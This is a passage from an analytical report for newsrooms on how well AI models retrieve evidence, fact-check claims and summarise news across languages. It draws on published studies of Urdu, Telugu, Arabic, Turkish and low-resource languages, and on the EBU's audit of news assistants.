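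The better of two embedding models ranked the right fact-check first for 38.8% of posts, in the top ten for 82.9% and in the top 20 for 88.5%. Even a perfect filter applied to the top 20 would therefore have missed the right fact-check for about one post in nine. Filtering with Qwen3 8B raised the share of correct first results to 63.1%, but Llama 3.1 8B left it almost unchanged at 38.9%. A simple similarity cut-off would not have helped, because wrong first results scored about as high as correct ones.

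The most frequently returned item was a fragment of web page code that software had mistakenly stored as a claim. It appeared in the top 20 results 159 times. Several bare web addresses also appeared repeatedly. A newsroom can remove such entries before it builds its index.

A skew towards certain topics is harder to correct. COVID-19 and vaccines accounted for 23.0% of the posts but 49.5% of the fact-checks returned, while politics accounted for 22.4% of the posts and 8.7% of the fact-checks. This could hurt a local desk checking claims about a minister or a mayor, because the search may favour stories that fact-checkers everywhere have covered. But the comparison doesn't account for the mix of topics in the collection. If half of its fact-checks concern COVID-19, an unbiased search would return many of them, and Vykopal and colleagues accept that the collection may cause part of the skew.

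The 38.8% figure probably also understates how useful the first result is. MultiClaim links a post only to the fact-checks that mention it. If a Spanish and a Portuguese site debunked the same rumour and only the Spanish one cited the post, returning the Portuguese article counts as an error. Such duplicates are probably most common for worldwide stories such as the pandemic.

### Searching in English for an Urdu claim

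If no earlier fact-check exists, the system has to search the web. Some 232 million people speak Urdu, but less than 0.5% of online content is in it. Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues (2025), in *UrduFactCheck*, compared three ways of searching. The first uses only Urdu queries and results. The second translates the query into English, searches in English and translates the results back into Urdu. The third starts in Urdu and adds translated English results only when it finds too little:

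evidence = Urdu results, if there are at least τ of them

evidence = Urdu results + translated English results, otherwise

The threshold τ was 5 in the default version. A combined F1 for each method, calculated here as the plain average of the published scores for true and false claims, gives these results:

| Macro-F1 | Urdu only | English added below five Urdu results | English search, translated back |
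|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 233 claims from FacTool-QA | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini, same claims | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, 142 claims from BingCheck | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini, same claims | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Searching in English gave the best result in all four cases. Adding English results only when there were few Urdu ones clearly helped in just one case. A likely reason is that the threshold is based on the number of results, not their quality, so five useless Urdu snippets are enough to prevent an English search.

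The systems were far from reliable even with English evidence. Of the FacTool-QA claims, 76% are true, so always answering "true" gives an F1 of 0.86 for true claims, higher than any system's. The macro-F1 of that strategy is only 0.43, though, because it never identifies any false claims. With the English search, GPT-4o recognised most of the false claims but also rejected many true ones.

The test also favours English searches because its claims came from English test sets, so evidence for them is likely to exist in English. Ahmad and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the claims into Urdu, and native speakers corrected the translations. For a claim about a decision by a council in Lahore, the only useful page might be in Urdu, and a system that searched only in English would miss it.

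Researchers examined 180 errors, 60 from each method. Missing or inaccurate evidence caused 29 of the 60 errors with Urdu search, 20 with English search and 10 with the mixed method. Faulty reasoning caused 16, 15 and 18, respectively. Because the samples were the same size, these counts show the mix of causes, not how many errors each method made. Although the mixed method had the fewest evidence errors in its sample, its verdicts were mostly no better than those with Urdu search alone.

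### What better evidence did in Telugu

*Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* uses the same 5,006 claims in both languages, which allows a closer comparison between them. The researchers collected the claims in English, and native speakers corrected a machine translation into Telugu. About half the claims are true, so a program can't score well by giving the same answer every time.

Its best results came from web pages that the dataset already listed as sources for each claim. A program extracted up to 3,000 characters of text relevant to the claim, in English even when the claim was in Telugu. The researchers also tested two versions of automatic retrieval, in which a small language model had to supply the documents. The table gives results for the more elaborate version.

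| F1, out of 100 | English, no evidence | English, listed pages | Telugu, no evidence | Telugu, automatic retrieval | Telugu, listed pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56.2 | 70.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.7 | 83.2 | 57.4 | 50.8 | 78.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 57.0 | 84.1 | 49.2 | 55.5 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.2 | 86.1 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.1 | 77.2 | 70.7 | 41.8 | 80.6 |

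Giving Llama 3 70B the listed pages reduced the gap between English and Telugu from 37 points to 6, as the evidence view predicts. But Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, had a gap of only 4 points without any evidence, which fits the view that newer models have mostly closed the gap. The pages raised Llama 3 8B's English score by almost 15 points but hardly improved its Telugu score, so finding the right page is of little use if the model can't relate it to the claim.

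Poor evidence could be worse than none. Automatic retrieval lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 29 points in Telugu and 16 in English. A desk that adds a search step should therefore compare the results with and without it.

The gain from the listed pages is probably inflated. Of the 2,438 false claims, 2,435 came from fact-checking sites, so the listed page may often be the fact-check itself, including its verdict. The model would then only have to repeat that verdict, as with the fact-checkers' summaries in FCTR, and would probably score lower on new claims.

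### Evidence that a small model cannot read

Even when a search finds the right document, it may be in a language that the model reads badly. Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy in small vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They started with an English dataset of claims, each with an image and the text needed to judge it, and used Google Translate to translate the claims and texts into eight other languages. Pairing every claim language with every evidence language gave 81 versions of the same 2,442 test items. The models had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

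Qwen3-VL 4B was right 55.0% of the time when the claim and evidence were both in English. The table shows its accuracy when one or both were in another language.

| Accuracy of Qwen3-VL 4B | Only the evidence in this language | Only the claim in this language | Both in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Vietnamese | 51.7% | 54.1% | 50.7% |
| Japanese | 51.8% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
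| Javanese | 47.7% | 48.3% | 45.2% |
| Welsh | 43.2% | 46.4% | 42.5% |
| Māori | 38.7% | 42.8% | 35.4% |
| Tigrinya | 37.0% | 40.1% | 35.0% |

The model did little better than guessing when the evidence was in Māori or Tigrinya. It did better with evidence in Javanese or Welsh, and its score fell only a few points with evidence in the four languages that have plenty of text. The language of the claim mattered almost as much as the language of the evidence, although Trieu and colleagues call the latter the dominant cause of the losses. The score fell 16 points when only the evidence was in Māori and 12 points when only the claim was.

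Weak search can't explain these losses, because every combination had the right evidence. The losses support the view that training is the cause, at least for small models in languages with very little text. Some of the loss may come from translation errors, since nobody corrected the machine translations into Māori or Tigrinya. Arabic and Turkish were not included. Both have an amount of text closer to that of Vietnamese than that of Māori, so a loss of a few points is a more reasonable guess for them than a very large one.

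ORBIT is also the name of the researchers' correction, which changes the model's internal numbers while it reads. As a model processes a text, it represents each token as a vector, and those vectors differ between an English text and its Māori translation. The researchers ran 372 examples through the model with the evidence in English and again with it in Māori, leaving the claim and image unchanged. For each example they averaged the vectors over the evidence and took the difference:

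shift = average for English evidence − average for Māori evidence

They then combined the 372 shifts into one. Whenever the model later reads Māori evidence, the program adds this shift, multiplied by a set strength, to the vector of each token:

corrected vector = original vector + strength × shift

This moves the Māori text towards where the model would have put the English text. The program calculates a separate shift for claims. Neither step retrains the model, but both need access to its internal numbers, so a newsroom could use the method only with an open model.

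The correction raised accuracy only slightly across the four languages with little text, by an average of 2.1 points for Qwen3-VL, 1.7 for Gemma 4 E2B and 3.9 for LFM2-VL 3B. Qwen3-VL had lost about 14 points with Māori evidence, averaged over all claim languages, and the correction recovered 1.8 of them. It also slightly lowered Qwen3-VL's F1 in the languages the model already handled well.

The correction beat translation into English on average for all three models and took less time. But the translation model was small and trained on passages of up to 512 tokens, and many of the evidence texts were longer. A desk with a better translator might well gain more from translating. The size of the shift may be more useful than the correction, because across the nine languages it predicted almost exactly how badly Qwen3-VL would do. A desk could use it to find the languages a model handles badly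 before labelling any claims, but only if it can inspect the model's internal numbers.

### News assistants in 14 languages

Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini combine all these steps. They decide whether to search, choose the query, read the results and cite sources, usually without showing an editor which step went wrong. The largest test of their answers about news in several languages is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), led by the BBC. Broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025 and collected 2,709 answers. Overall, 45% of the answers had a significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind.

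The 22 broadcasters took part in languages including English and Georgian, but not Arabic or Turkish. Four asked the questions in English, and the other 18 translated them. Each broadcaster's journalists then judged the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated fact from opinion.

The error rates are hard to compare across languages. Different journalists rated the Georgian and Spanish answers, and a stricter newsroom would report more errors in its language. The prompts also asked the assistants to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible. A higher error rate in one language could therefore come from the assistant, the raters or a broadcaster's website that is hard to search. A sound comparison would need bilingual journalists to rate answers in both languages.

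The published figures do allow a rough comparison between the BBC's answers and those of all 22 broadcasters:

| Answers with a significant problem | BBC | All 22 broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity | about a third each | 37%, 36% and 30% |
| Gemini | about half | 76% |
| All four assistants | 37% | 45% |

Gemini accounts for nearly all of the difference. It did much worse outside the BBC, and 72% of its answers overall had a significant sourcing problem. The other three assistants did about as badly for the BBC, in English, as across the 14 languages, which supports the EBU's conclusion that the problem occurs "regardless of language or territory".

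Sourcing problems include answers with no source and answers whose cited source does not support them, and they can occur even when the search works. When Radio France asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini found a satirical Radio France programme, presented its jokes as fact and named the programme as its source. However, the link it gave led to a video by *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, which contained none of the information.

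The rate of significant problems varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found them in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, and in 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Answers about fast-moving stories were the worst. Most of the questions concerned international news that media in many languages had covered. Broadcasters could add questions about local issues, but the 45% figure excludes them. It is therefore weak evidence about claims that only a few local outlets have covered, where a difference between languages is most likely.

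Assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including the local ones. An editor can't count on an assistant to decline when it has found nothing useful.

### Which sources a search returns

Two audits from 2026 tested the influence of search more directly. The seven models in Gazzetta's Persian audit gave similarly slanted answers when they shared a search index, but their slant scores spread out again when each used its own search tool. The models were the same in both conditions, so most of the spread must have come from the searches.

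In Narrative Monitor's September 2026 audits, Russian state-linked media appeared with 14 of the 98 Russian answers and none of the 98 English ones. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although several answers may have drawn on the same few pages. Because an answer can cite a state outlet to contradict it, the count measures exposure to these sources, not the number of false answers.

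Exposure to misleading pages still matters for a fact-checker, because false details in relevant evidence did more damage than missing evidence in Shah's tests. Where few independent outlets publish in a language, misleading pages in that language face less competition in search results. Adding an English search, as Ahmad and colleagues did, would bring in other sources, but it might also push aside the local reporting needed to check a claim.

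### How much of the gap evidence explains

The evidence view holds that a system's verdict depends heavily on the evidence it finds, and that differences in evidence explain most of the gap between languages. The Telugu results and the Persian audit both support the first claim, even allowing for published verdicts in the Telugu evidence. Whether the second claim holds depends on the model. Small models failed in Māori and Tigrinya even when given the right evidence, and Llama 3 8B could make little use of English pages when the claim was in Telugu. For such systems, a better search engine would leave most of the problem unsolved.

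The view is more plausible for a leading model working in Arabic or Turkish, because the model probably reads both that language and English well, so the larger remaining difference is in search. No study in this section resolves this by swapping the evidence found in the two languages.

Even a clear result from such a swap would not fully separate the effects of search from those of training, because the model makes some of the decisions about searching. In Gazzetta's audit, Gemini searched the web far less often for Persian prompts than for the same prompts in English. The model may have learned when to search mostly from English examples, so what looks like a lack of evidence may be the result of training when the model answers without searching. A newsroom can avoid this problem by requiring a search for every claim, but it can do less when nobody has reported a fact in any language the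 system searches.

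## How often models invent content in Arabic and other languages

An editor who wants a summary gives the model the article. The model doesn't need to search for sources, so any unsupported content comes from the model itself. The most direct way to count such content is to have native speakers compare each summary with its article. Researchers at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia did this for Arabic in *AraHalluEval*.

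### Errors in Arabic summaries

The researchers took 100 Arabic news articles from XL-Sum and had 12 models summarise each in one sentence. Two native speakers marked every summary for eight types of error, and a third settled their disagreements. The examples below are invented and assume an article reporting that a fire injured twelve workers at a factory in Bursa and that police are investigating.

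| Error type | Example in a summary |
|---|---|
| Named entity | The fire was in Izmir |
| Value | It injured twenty workers |
| Fabrication | The owner apologised to the families |
| Inference | Arson caused the fire |
| Grammar | A wrong verb form makes the workers the cause of the fire |
| Context inconsistency | The police have closed their investigation |
| Instruction inconsistency | The summary has three sentences instead of one |
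| Code-switching | An English word appears in the Arabic sentence |

The study calls the first five types "factual" errors and the other three "faithfulness" errors. But the annotators checked the summaries only against the articles, so the "factual" errors are mostly faithfulness errors too. Instruction inconsistency and code-switching don't always involve invented content. One mistake may also count twice; for example, "in Izmir" is a wrong name and also contradicts the article.

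Counting errors per summary favours models that write little, because a summary that states one fact has fewer chances to go wrong than one that states five. The study therefore also reports hallucination density:

density = wrong facts in the summary / all facts in the summary

Models can rank differently on errors per summary and on the share of facts that are wrong. Summaries by Noon, a model built for Arabic, contained an average of 0.83 "factual" errors, and those by the multilingual model Bloom contained 0.78. Yet 28% of the facts in Noon's summaries were wrong, compared with 54% in Bloom's. Dividing errors per summary by the share of wrong facts suggests that Noon's summaries contained about three facts each and Bloom's about one and a half. Summaries by GPT-4o and o3, both from OpenAI, contained about five and still had the fewest errors.

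| Model | Built for Arabic | Average score | Fabrications per summary | Share of stated facts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.105 | 0.01 | 2.1% |
| o3 | No | 0.145 | 0.02 | 3.2% |
| Allam 7B | Yes | 0.215 | 0.01 | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 0.245 | 0.03 | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 0.477 | 0.10 | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 0.515 | 0.19 | 21.2% |
| Jais 6.7B | Yes | 0.638 | 0.21 | 34.4% |
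| QwQ-32B | No | 0.730 | 0.08 | 14.7% |
| Noon 7B | Yes | 0.743 | 0.31 | 27.7% |
| Bloom 7.1B | No | 0.783 | 0.51 | 54.5% |
| Gemma | No | 0.925 | 0.43 | 41.0% |
| Fanar 9B | Yes | 1.172 | 0.46 | 48.6% |

The average score is the mean of a model's "factual" and "faithfulness" errors per summary, so the total number of errors is twice as high. GPT-4o made about 0.2 errors per summary, Allam 0.4 and Fanar 2.3. (Bloom's published average looks like a slip, because its two totals give 0.90.)

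Fanar made about eleven times as many errors in Arabic as GPT-4o. But a model's average score is a poor guide to how often it invents content. QwQ-32B scored worse than Jais, mainly because it put foreign words into its summaries (0.46 per summary), even though it fabricated content less than half as often. Fabrication is harder for an editor to catch than a stray foreign word, because an invented detail, such as an apology from a factory owner, reads like the rest of the summary.

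GPT-4o and Allam each fabricated content once in 100 summaries. With so few summaries, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Allam's remaining errors were mostly unsupported inferences and departures from the article. The summaries were one sentence long, which leaves little room for invented content, so fabrication may be more common in the longer summaries that newsrooms often need.

### Whether Arabic-built models invent less

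The summarisation results in *AraHalluEval* do not support its conclusion that Arabic models consistently invented less than multilingual ones. On average, 29% of the facts stated by the four Arabic-built models were wrong, compared with 32% for the four multilingual models of similar size. This difference was not statistically significant, as chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six (p = 0.161). The Arabic-built models did no better on the average score, with 0.69 against 0.68.

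The differences within the Arabic-built group were much larger than the difference between the groups. Allam's developers trained it on 4 trillion English tokens and then on 1.2 trillion Arabic and English tokens. Fanar's developers started from Google's Gemma 2 and added 1 trillion Arabic and English tokens. Fanar's average score was more than five times Allam's, although the amount of added training was broadly similar. Allam had a significantly lower density than Qwen2.5, the best of the small multilingual models (p = 0.019), but this isn't evidence that Arabic-built models in general do better.

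The claim has more support in question answering. The researchers also asked the models 300 Arabic questions without giving them any text to consult. The Arabic-built models made about 1.0 "factual" errors per answer and the multilingual ones about 1.15, a highly significant difference. But the statistical test treated every answer as a separate piece of evidence, although there were only four models in each group. The result shows that these four Arabic-built models made fewer errors than the four multilingual ones, but it can't show that training on Arabic was the reason.

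For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) put 827 Arabic questions to 17 models and had people mark the answers. GPT-5 invented facts in 25.2% of its answers and Claude Opus 4 in 33.0%, the two lowest rates. Seven of the models had also written summaries for the researchers' earlier study.

| Model | Wrong facts in Arabic summaries | Answers with invented facts in HalluScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 41.2% |
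| o3 | 3.2% | 80.1% |
| Allam | 6.6% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5% | 57.7% |
| Noon | 27.7% | 85.0% |
| Jais | 34.4% | 80.4% |
| Fanar | 48.6% | 79.3% |

Allam, which had come close to the best models on summaries, fell well behind GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on question answering. The o3 model was one of the most faithful summarisers but invented answers to four questions in five. A model that keeps to a supplied article may still make things up when it answers from memory, so a newsroom can't use a model's question-answering score to predict how faithful its summaries will be.

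The HalluScore rates are high by design. The researchers first tried 1,153 questions on the same 17 models and kept only the 327 on which at least three models had invented something. They then wrote 500 more that exploited the same weaknesses. One question asks when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule, which it was never under. GPT-5 would presumably invent content far less often on ordinary questions. The researchers also counted "I don't know" as free of hallucination, so a model could get a low rate by declining to answer as well as by answering correctly.

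HalluScore can't settle whether Arabic training helps a model of a given size, because the four models built for Arabic have 7 to 9 billion parameters and the study included no general models that small. Still, it shows that a newsroom should not assume a model built for Arabic is the safer choice.

Results on questions about Arab culture offer slight evidence that Arabic-focused training helps. GPT-5's rate of invented answers rose from 25.2% overall to 33.4% on these questions, and Claude Opus 4's rose from 33.0% to 45.5%. Allam's rate hardly changed, and Jais's fell by about four percentage points. Knowledge of the region may have partly offset the small size of these two models. But Fanar and Noon did worse on cultural questions, and Allam still invented answers about twice as often as GPT-5. The results don't cover dialect, because the researchers rewrote questions with dialect wording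 in Modern Standard Arabic.

### The same questions in Arabic and English

*AraHalluEval* compares Arabic with English only on question answering, so it can't show whether models summarise less faithfully in Arabic. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate TruthfulQA, an English test built around common misconceptions, and corrected the translation by hand. They then asked five models 737 questions in both languages and counted any answer that did not match the reference as a hallucination.

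| Answers counted as hallucinations | English | Arabic | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.5% | 44.8% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.2% | 51.9% | 3.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 49.7% | 52.4% | 2.7 |
| o3 | 54.8% | 64.9% | 10.1 |
| Allam | 61.6% | 66.6% | 5.0 |

All five models did worse in Arabic than in English, by 4.8 points on average. A gap as small as GPT-4o's could be due to chance, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce gaps in the same direction for all five (p = 0.028). Even Allam did better in English, which is less surprising given how much English text it was trained on.

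The gap would probably be narrower on new questions, because TruthfulQA has been public in English for years and models may have trained on it, while the Arabic version was new. Many of the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests also circulate in English. The more important limitation for a newsroom is that the models answered from memory, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence about summaries of a supplied article.

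### Why two multilingual studies disagree

If a shortage of training text causes models to invent more content, rates of invention should be higher in languages with less text. Two studies looked for this pattern and reached opposite conclusions.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no such pattern in 30 languages. They had GPT-4 write about 51,000 questions from Wikipedia articles, and 11 small open models (roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters) answered them at length without seeing the articles. There were too many answers to check by hand, so the researchers trained another model to compare each answer with its article and flag unsupported tokens.

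Such a detector makes mistakes of its own, and the researchers used its precision and recall to correct for them:

estimated rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens as unsupported. If its precision is 60%, 600 of those are actually unsupported. If its recall is 75%, those 600 are three quarters of all the unsupported tokens, so the true total is 800, or 8% of the text.

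Estimated this way, the average rate was between 7% and 12%, depending on the model. The lowest rate was in Sindhi, at 5.8%, although the Sindhi Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. The highest was in Hebrew, at 16.8%. The rates did not correlate with the size of a language's Wikipedia or its share of Common Crawl. Models wrote longer answers in languages they knew better, so those answers contained more invented tokens in total, but not a higher proportion of invented tokens.

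The study also offers some of the few figures for Turkish. Using human annotations to correct the detector, the researchers estimated these rates for three models:

| Share of tokens unsupported | Arabic | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 8B | 4.5% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.2% | 13.2% |

All three rates were higher in Turkish, but they typically varied by several points between runs, and the two languages were tested on different questions. It is therefore uncertain which language has the higher rates.

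Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found the pattern that the earlier study had not. They gave five models a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appeared word for word in the passage. A detector then flagged tokens in the models' answers that the passage did not support. They built training data for 215 languages and detectors for 30, but published hallucination rates for only four.

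| Answers with at least one flagged token | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito Qwen 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito Llama 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The order of the languages is the same for all five models. This is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations, because each model was tested with the same questions and the same detector for each language.

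The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| | Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | Thoresen and Smart |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Long answers from memory | Answers from a supplied passage |
| Models | 11, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters | 5, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters |
| Languages with published rates | 30 | 4 |
| Training data for the detector | Errors planted by GPT-4, machine-translated | Errors planted by GPT-5-mini in each language |
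| Correction for detector errors | Yes | No |
| More invention in languages with less text | No | Yes |

The task may explain part of the conflict. A model with a weak command of Sindhi can write a short, general answer with few details to get wrong, which keeps its rate of invented content per token low. When a question asks for a specific name or date from a passage, the model has to read the passage correctly, and it is more likely to get the answer wrong if its command of the language is weak.

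The detectors are another likely cause. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct answers in English and 15% in Icelandic, a model that never invents anything will appear to do so in 1% and 15% of its answers. Those figures are not far from the best Icelandic results above. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may inflate their rates, particularly in lower-resource languages. They add that Icelandic words tend to split into more tokens, giving the detector more chances to flag something.

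False alarms by the detector are unlikely to explain all of the invented content it reported. The detector labelled around 90% of tokens correctly in both Danish and German, yet Qwen3 14B's rate was three times as high in Danish as in German. With the same detector, the Icelandic rate also fell from 60% for the smallest model to 18% for the best one, so much of the smallest model's rate must come from its answers rather than from detector errors.

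The correction used in the 30-language study also has a weakness, because the researchers estimated precision and recall for 25 of the languages from errors planted by GPT-4. If a model's natural errors in Sindhi are harder to detect than planted ones, as they may be, the estimated error rate for Sindhi is too low. The researchers checked their method against human annotations in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and the two sets of estimates agreed well. But all five languages have a fair amount of text available, so the check does not cover the languages with little text that the conflict is about.

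Thoresen and Smart's results are more relevant to summaries because their models were given the source text. Based on these results, small models probably add more unsupported content in a language like Icelandic than in English, though the size of the difference is uncertain. We can't infer from the four languages they tested how Arabic or Turkish would compare.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that models whose makers list more supported languages invented content more often. EuroLLM, which supports 35 languages, had higher rates than Gemma 2, for which Google lists only English. The comparison covered only six model families, so other differences between them could explain the result. The finding is still a reason not to treat a long list of supported languages as a sign of reliability.

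### The case that summaries are equally faithful

Min and colleagues make the strongest claim that models are equally faithful across languages. They compared summaries of the same documents in English and Chinese and called faithfulness "an inherent property of LLMs". They infer that improvements made in one language should carry over to others.

Their evidence is that the mix of error types was similar in both languages, but a similar mix doesn't imply a similar rate. Suppose a model makes five errors in names and five in numbers in English, and ten of each in Chinese. The mix would be identical, but the Chinese summaries would contain twice as many errors.

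The human ratings in the same study show a clear difference in the rate.

| Faithfulness, out of 100 | English | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4 | 82.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.0 | 80.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.0 | 78.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2 | 80.3 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.1 | 78.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5 | 77.1 | 6.4 |

All six models were less faithful in Chinese, by about 7 points on average. Within each language, the best and worst models were less than 6 points apart. In this comparison, language mattered at least as much as the choice of model, which goes against the view that the gap between languages is small.

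The ratings also fit poorly with the training view. Chinese has a huge amount of text online, yet the ratings for Qwen, a Chinese model, dropped as much as GPT-4o's. Part of the gap may come from the test. The Chinese documents were GPT-4o translations of English ones, and bilingual reviewers saw only the sentences that a second model had flagged. The raters also saw arguments and a provisional label from Llama 3.1 70B, whose faithfulness scores matched human scores less closely in Chinese than in English. Poor arguments or labels in Chinese could have led the raters to mark faithful sentences as errors or to miss real errors.

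Fahimi and colleagues' results appear to give broader support to the idea that models invent content about equally often across languages. Their LLM judge scored summaries in ten languages for freedom from hallucination, and every average was between 9.95 and 10 out of 10.

The researchers describe such scores as a failure of measurement rather than evidence that the languages are equal, because a judge that gives almost everything full marks can't rank anything. On a set of English-language contracts, the same kind of judge separated eight models by less than a quarter of a percentage point, although they ranged from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers asked for a single 100-word summary of several documents, hallucination scores fell to between 3.6 and 7. A manual check of 30 low-scoring summaries found that the judge had mostly misclassified omitted details as invented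 ones, so its low scores were not a reliable sign of invention.

Human ratings on a coarse scale have a similar ceiling. In *AraHalluEval*, annotators also rated each summary from 1 to 5 for how accurately it reflected the article. GPT-4o, o3, Allam and DeepSeek-R1 all received a 5, although DeepSeek-R1 had more than twice as many marked errors as GPT-4o. A difference that large between languages would not show up on such a scale either.

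Near-perfect scores may also depend on which model acts as judge. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), two models checked the same 1,000 Bangla summaries for hallucinations. GPT-5.2 found none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5% of the summaries.

The choice of languages further limits the case for parity. Min and colleagues tested two languages, both with abundant text. The ten tested by Fahimi and colleagues were English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Dutch and two varieties of Portuguese. None is a lower-resource language, and neither study included Arabic or Turkish. The ten-language study also used text unlike news, taken from screenshots of software, such as a page of camera settings. Professional translators had translated this text from English into the other languages.

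Leading models may be as accurate in Arabic as in English, since they make few errors in any language when they have the article. GPT-4o made one fabrication in 100 Arabic summaries, so it is unlikely to invent content much more often in Arabic than in English. But subtler errors, such as unsupported inferences, were more common, and no study here compares their rates in Arabic and English summaries of the same articles.

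### What is known about Turkish summaries

The evidence for Turkish is thinner, because most of the Turkish summaries that people have rated came from older systems. *SEAHORSE* (2023) contains 96,645 summaries in Turkish and five other languages, with human ratings on six aspects of quality, including whether the article supports what the summary states. Researchers built it to train and test automatic scoring, and its summaries predate the models that newsrooms now use.

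In an earlier study, *mFACE* (2022), people rated XL-Sum article summaries written by models trained for the task. In Arabic, the models' average quality ratings reached 0.96, almost the same as the 0.97 for the BBC's own summaries. In Turkish they reached only 0.88, compared with 0.95 for the BBC's. The ratings cover overall quality, so a summary may lose marks for clumsy wording as well as for invented content.

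More recent work on Turkish does not measure how often models invent content. *Cetvel* (2025), a broad set of Turkish tests, gives many open models automatic scores for summarisation, but these scores do not count invented details. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), which covers Turkish and Arabic, tests whether models can find errors planted in texts, and *HalluTruthQA* (2026) tests a similar skill in Arabic.

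No study discussed here has native speakers count the errors in Turkish summaries by a model released since 2024, as *AraHalluEval* did for Arabic. An editor in Istanbul can't safely rely on the Arabic figures, because they varied widely between models and a model that does well in Arabic may not do well in Turkish. The figures also don't cover Turkish summaries of English or Arabic articles, where the model has to translate as well as summarise.

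## How translation changes the meaning of a summary

When a Turkish newsroom wants a Turkish summary of an English or Arabic report, the model has to translate as well as summarise. Either task can cause meaning drift, which is a change in the claims, who makes them or how certain they sound. Drift can be harder to spot than an invented detail, because a summary may have every name and number right and still present a rumour as fact.

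### Three ways to produce a cross-lingual summary

A model can produce a summary in another language in several ways. For a Turkish summary of an English article, for example, it can summarise the article in English and then translate the summary. It can also translate the whole article and then summarise the translation, or write the Turkish summary directly from the English article in response to a single prompt.

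Summarising first leaves only a few sentences to translate, but the translation step no longer has access to the article. The English word "uncle", for example, can be *amca* (a father's brother) or *dayı* (a mother's brother) in Turkish. If the article explains which it is but the English summary doesn't, the model has to guess. Translating first keeps that information, but gives the model far more text to mistranslate. The model then has to summarise in Turkish, which it may read less well than English. Writing the Turkish summary directly from the English article takes only one step, but leaves no intermediate text that an editor could check for the cause of an error.

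Errors from two steps add up. Suppose 95% of the English summaries are faithful and 95% of the translations keep the meaning. If the two kinds of error are independent:

share of sound results = 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

If translation and summarisation are each 95% reliable and their errors are independent, about 90% of the Turkish summaries are sound. A desk that produces 40 a day should expect about four bad ones, compared with two if it needed no translation. The assumption of independence matters little, since 90% would be sound if the two errors never affected the same summary and 95% if they always did. Adding a step has a larger effect. If a tool translates an Arabic article into English, summarises it and then translates the summary into Turkish, three steps at 95% leave only 86% of the results sound.

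This calculation applies when the model summarises first. When it translates first, a mistranslated sentence matters only if the summary uses it. A summary that drew on three random sentences of a 30-sentence article would use a given mistranslated sentence only 10% of the time. But news summaries rely heavily on an article's opening, so an error there is much more likely to affect the summary.

### The three routes compared in 24 languages

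In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, published in June 2026, Ryu, Liu and colleagues tested all three routes. They used 200 English news articles with expert-prepared reference summaries, which Google Translate translated into 24 languages, including Arabic and Turkish. Four open models with 2 to 20 billion parameters wrote the summaries. An LLM judge scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, of which consistency is the closest to faithfulness.

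| Consistency, out of 5 | Qwen3.5 2B | Tiny Aya 3.35B | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English summary, no translation | 4.42 | 4.46 | 4.80 | 4.61 |
| Turkish, summarised first | 3.12 | 3.97 | 4.19 | 4.15 |
| Turkish, translated first | 3.13 | 4.05 | 4.24 | 3.55 |
| Turkish, direct | 3.01 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Arabic, summarised first | 3.40 | 4.04 | 4.37 | 4.19 |
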